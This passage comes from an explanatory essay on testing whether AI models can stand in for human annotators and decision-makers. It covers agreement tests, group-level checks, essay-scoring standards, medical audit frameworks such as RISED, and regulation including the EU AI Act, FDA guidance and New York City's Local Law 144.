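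Omar and colleagues chose 10% because it worked well in simulations where the right answers were known. With 200 items, 98% of the models that were better than the human annotators passed, and fewer than 5% of the worse ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the better ones passed. This is good evidence that the test can separate better annotators from worse ones. It doesn't show that a 10% rise in disagreement is harmless, since the same rise might be trivial for restaurant ratings but unacceptable for threats of violence.

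They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95, or 47%. The second figure favours the models, because they had up to five chances to pass on the same items, one with each prompt. A researcher should choose the prompt using one set of items and run the test on another.

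Whether a model passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 models tested on restaurant reviews passed at predicting the star rating. With the standard prompt, none passed at judging how persuasive an argument was, how severe hate speech was, how well a caption fitted a picture or how lonely a writer felt. On loneliness, agreement between people was 0.90, and replacing one label with the best model's reduced it to 0.61. So a model's success on one labelling task is weak evidence that it can take over another.

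One dataset of small photographs also had known right answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. The average person was right on 94% of the photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In the simulations, a model that answered at random started to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that level, including those that recorded which of two images, videos or synthetic voices people preferred.

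Passing shows only that the model can stand in for one typical annotator, so it doesn't justify replacing a whole panel. Many projects use the majority vote of three or more people, which is usually more accurate than any one of them.

Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators. By Lipton's argument, replacing the annotators with the model loses nothing on those errors, since the annotators make them too, but the errors still matter to anyone who treats the labels as the truth.

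### Passing while ignoring a minority

Suppose ten people judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe, and nine say it is and one says it isn't. A random panel of three will be unanimous 70% of the time. If a model that always answers "safe" replaces one panel member at random, unanimity rises to 80%, because the model sometimes takes the dissenter's place. If the model answered "unsafe" instead, the panel would never be unanimous. A model therefore scores better on the test by agreeing with the majority, which is right if the dissenter made a mistake but wrong if the dissenter noticed something the others missed.

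Omar and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with two groups of annotators. A model that followed the larger group could pass even when it was somewhat less reliable than the people it replaced, while a model that faithfully followed a much smaller group rarely passed.

Their remedy is to run the test separately within each group. They tried this on 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety by 123 people, whom they sorted into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the test used everyone's labels. Only Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among the 22 Latinx annotators, who agreed with one another more than members of any other group did.

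These failures were narrow and could be due to chance. If the results were independent, a model with a 95% chance of passing each of the 13 tests would pass all of them only about half the time. The passes are also uncertain, because agreement was below the recommended 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups. The result is a good reason to collect more labels from Latinx annotators before using those three models, but it doesn't establish that Gemma represents every group well.

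Researchers who don't know their annotators' groups can use an equivalence version of the test, which also fails a model for making the labels too uniform. This version suits a study of how opinions differ, but it is a poor choice when there is a right answer, because it would fail a model for being more accurate than people. It also needs more data. In simulations with a slightly larger margin, a model exactly as reliable as the annotators passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

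### Essay scores and the direction of errors

Agreement alone doesn't show whether a model is systematically harsher on one group. Testing organisations that score essays by machine have checked for this for years. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who worked at the American testing organisation ETS, set out a widely used list of checks in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012):

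- Machine and human scores should agree at 0.70 or more on a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily.
- This agreement should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human graders.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score.
- Within each group of test takers, the two averages should be within 0.10 standard deviations.

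The limit for groups is stricter because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall average. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of one point, and the machine scores 900 essays by native speakers 0.02 points too high on average and 100 essays by other writers 0.20 points too low. Its average over all 1,000 essays is only 0.002 points too low, but its error for the second group is twice the limit.

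This check treats the human score as correct. If graders unfairly mark down an unfamiliar dialect, a machine that copies them will pass and a fairer machine may fail. Having several graders re-mark a sample of essays more carefully could help reveal such errors.

### What an audit adds

A developer can run all these tests on data it chose and publish only the summary. An auditor needs the result for each case to calculate Ω, the share of cases that only the person gets right. Each record should include the model's answer and score, a person's answer given before seeing the model's, the outcome if known, and the groups that the subject of the case belongs to. The auditor also needs the model's version and threshold, since a change in either can change which cases the model gets wrong.

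The auditor should choose the cases too. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the health software company Epic that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model had passed internal benchmarks, but when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Epic later revised the model.

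Testing a model on an independent sample won't reveal that its target was badly chosen. Another model described in the paper selected patients for extra care by predicting how much they would cost. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so the model gave them lower scores. It could predict spending well for every group and still fail to select the patients who needed help most. An auditor has to check whether the target measures what the decision is supposed to achieve.

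An auditor can recommend a model for one role, type of case or site and leave the rest to people, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from other streets.

Approval also has to expire or depend on continued checks. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth that had done well where researchers developed it. On 87,662 deliveries elsewhere, its AUC was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Refitting the model to local data raised this to 0.75. A hospital that relied on the original result would not have known about the drop in performance, so each new site should run its own test before use and repeat it after every update.

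### A framework with pass marks

RISED itself turns part of an audit into a set of automatic tests for medical models. The name stands for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. For each of its main measures, the software calculates a 95% confidence interval. The model passes if the whole interval is within the limit, fails if the whole interval is outside it, and otherwise gets an "inconclusive" verdict. Three of the measures bear on a model's error pattern:

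- Reliability is how often a decision flips when someone records the same facts slightly differently. The limit is 5%.
- Inclusivity is the difference in AUC between the groups for which the model works best and worst. The limit is 0.05.
- Sensitivity here means something different from the share of ill people found. It is the largest share of patients whose result changes when the decision threshold moves from 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The limit is 10%.

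Bellibatlu and colleagues trained their own models on one synthetic and six real datasets. Three of the real ones show how the verdicts differ:

| Data | Decisions flipped | AUC gap between groups | Changed by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records of diabetes patients (99,492) | 0.04%, pass | 0.262, fail | 49.1%, fail |
| National survey, 2023 (27,114) | 1.7%, pass | 0.183, fail | 32.5%, fail |
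| National health examinations, 2021–2023 (4,096) | 2.7%, pass | 0.075, inconclusive | 9.8%, inconclusive |

The "inconclusive" verdict is the most useful part of the design because it distinguishes a model that has no gap from one tested on too little data to find a gap. The tests also show that a model can be very stable and still work much worse for some groups.

The threshold test is harder to defend. Suppose a model correctly gives a fifth of patients a 20% risk. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would change the result for all of them, so the model would fail for giving accurate risks. A model that gave only extreme scores could pass even if those scores were wrong. The third model did better largely because its data included a diagnostic blood test for diabetes, which put most of its scores far from the threshold. The software can also report changes between thresholds of 0.3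 and 0.7, which is closer to what a hospital might do.

The verdicts depend on adjustable limits. On the synthetic patients, an average of 6.4% of decisions flipped, with an interval from 5.8% to 7.0%. That result fails at the default limit of 5% but passes at 7.5%. A developer who chose the limit after seeing the result could get either verdict, so the hospital or regulator should set the limit before the test.

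None of the framework's limits depends on how well people do the job. A model with an AUC gap of 0.08 would fail even if doctors' judgements had a gap of 0.15, and one with a gap of 0.04 could pass even if doctors had none. So although the framework is a reasonable way to find faults that need investigation, it can't show whether replacing people would make patients better or worse off. The experiments also don't show that models which pass do better in hospitals, because nobody used these models to treat patients.

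The equity test compares a model's scores with a separate measure of how much care patients need. Bellibatlu and colleagues sensibly leave it out of the overall verdict. In the hospital diabetes records, the scores had a correlation of 0.15 with one measure of need and 0.76 with another, so a developer could choose the measure that made the model look better.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Three of its articles bear most directly on error patterns:

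- Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use a system instructions covering its accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.
- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life, and requires developers to state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions.

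These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for an appropriate level of accuracy and does not generally require systems to perform as well as people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the European Commission takes accuracy here to mean a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, rather than the share of answers it gets right. Developers must list and justify their measures and document accuracy for relevant groups. In most cases they assess their own compliance. European standards bodies are drafting a technical standard, but it will probably specify how to measure and document performance and let developers set the minimum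 acceptable performance.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that this leaves open:

1. *Which measures to use.* Overall accuracy, sensitivity and precision can rank the same models differently.
2. *How to combine them.* The popular F1 score averages precision and sensitivity in a way that hides which is lower. If 100 people have melanoma, a model with 90% precision and 50% sensitivity misses 50 of them and raises about 6 false alarms. One with 50% precision and 90% sensitivity misses 10 and raises 90. Both have an F1 score of 0.64.
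3. *Which data to test on.* A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of Black patients and still include very few Black women. If photographs of one patient appear in both the training and the test data, the result may also overstate how well the model will do on new patients.
4. *Where to set the pass mark.* A developer could compare the model with the average person or the best one, on one measure or all of them, and for everyone together or for each group.

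The standard a model should meet also depends on what it replaces. A skin cancer model that takes over yearly check-ups from dermatologists should outperform them, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. A lower standard may be enough for one that only adds to visits to a family doctor. Two developers could therefore have good reasons to set very different standards for the same software. A regulator can use the documentation to judge those reasons, but only if it has staff who can understand them.

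The duty of human oversight in Article 14 has a similar gap. Overseers must be able to override the system, but they don't have to catch any set share of its errors. Shi and colleagues' raters were also free to reject the model's suggestions, but often failed to. A developer could meet the duty more convincingly by testing overseers on cases with known errors and reporting how many they corrected.

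### American rules on medical devices and hiring

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI. It recommends that developers describe their training and test data, report performance by characteristics such as sex, age and race, and explain how they will monitor a device after release. FDA guidance isn't binding, and the draft sets no general pass mark.

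Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the developer to show that the new device is as safe and effective as one already on sale. This could allow the gradual decline described earlier, if each device is slightly worse than the last in a way that the tests can't detect. For software that helps doctors read images, the FDA has often looked at studies of doctors working with and without it. Those studies are good evidence about assistance, but they don't show what would happen if the software replaced the doctors.

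New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The audit centres on the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. For the pymetrics models described earlier, the overall rate for Black applicants was 0.90 times the rate for white applicants. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the New York law doesn't forbid tools with a lower ratio.

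The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool selects good candidates. Software that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 and do very well in the audit, but the employer would learn nothing about the qualified people it turned away. The employer doesn't have to calculate the same ratios for its own recruiters either, so candidates can't tell whether the tool treats their group better or worse than people did.

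| | Measurement | Disclosure | Pass mark | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required, with measures the developer justifies | To users of the system, and to authorities | "Appropriate" accuracy, with no number | Not required |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Recommended, including by group | To the FDA, and to users through labelling | None in general | Not required in general |
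| New York City Local Law 144 | Required, for selection rates by group | Public summary | None | Not required |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does use a human standard, the careful and competent driver mentioned earlier. Such a standard is easier to apply to driving than to hiring, because crashes are visible and police have counted them for decades. An employer that wanted to meet a similar standard would first have to find out how often its recruiters reject people who would have done the job well.
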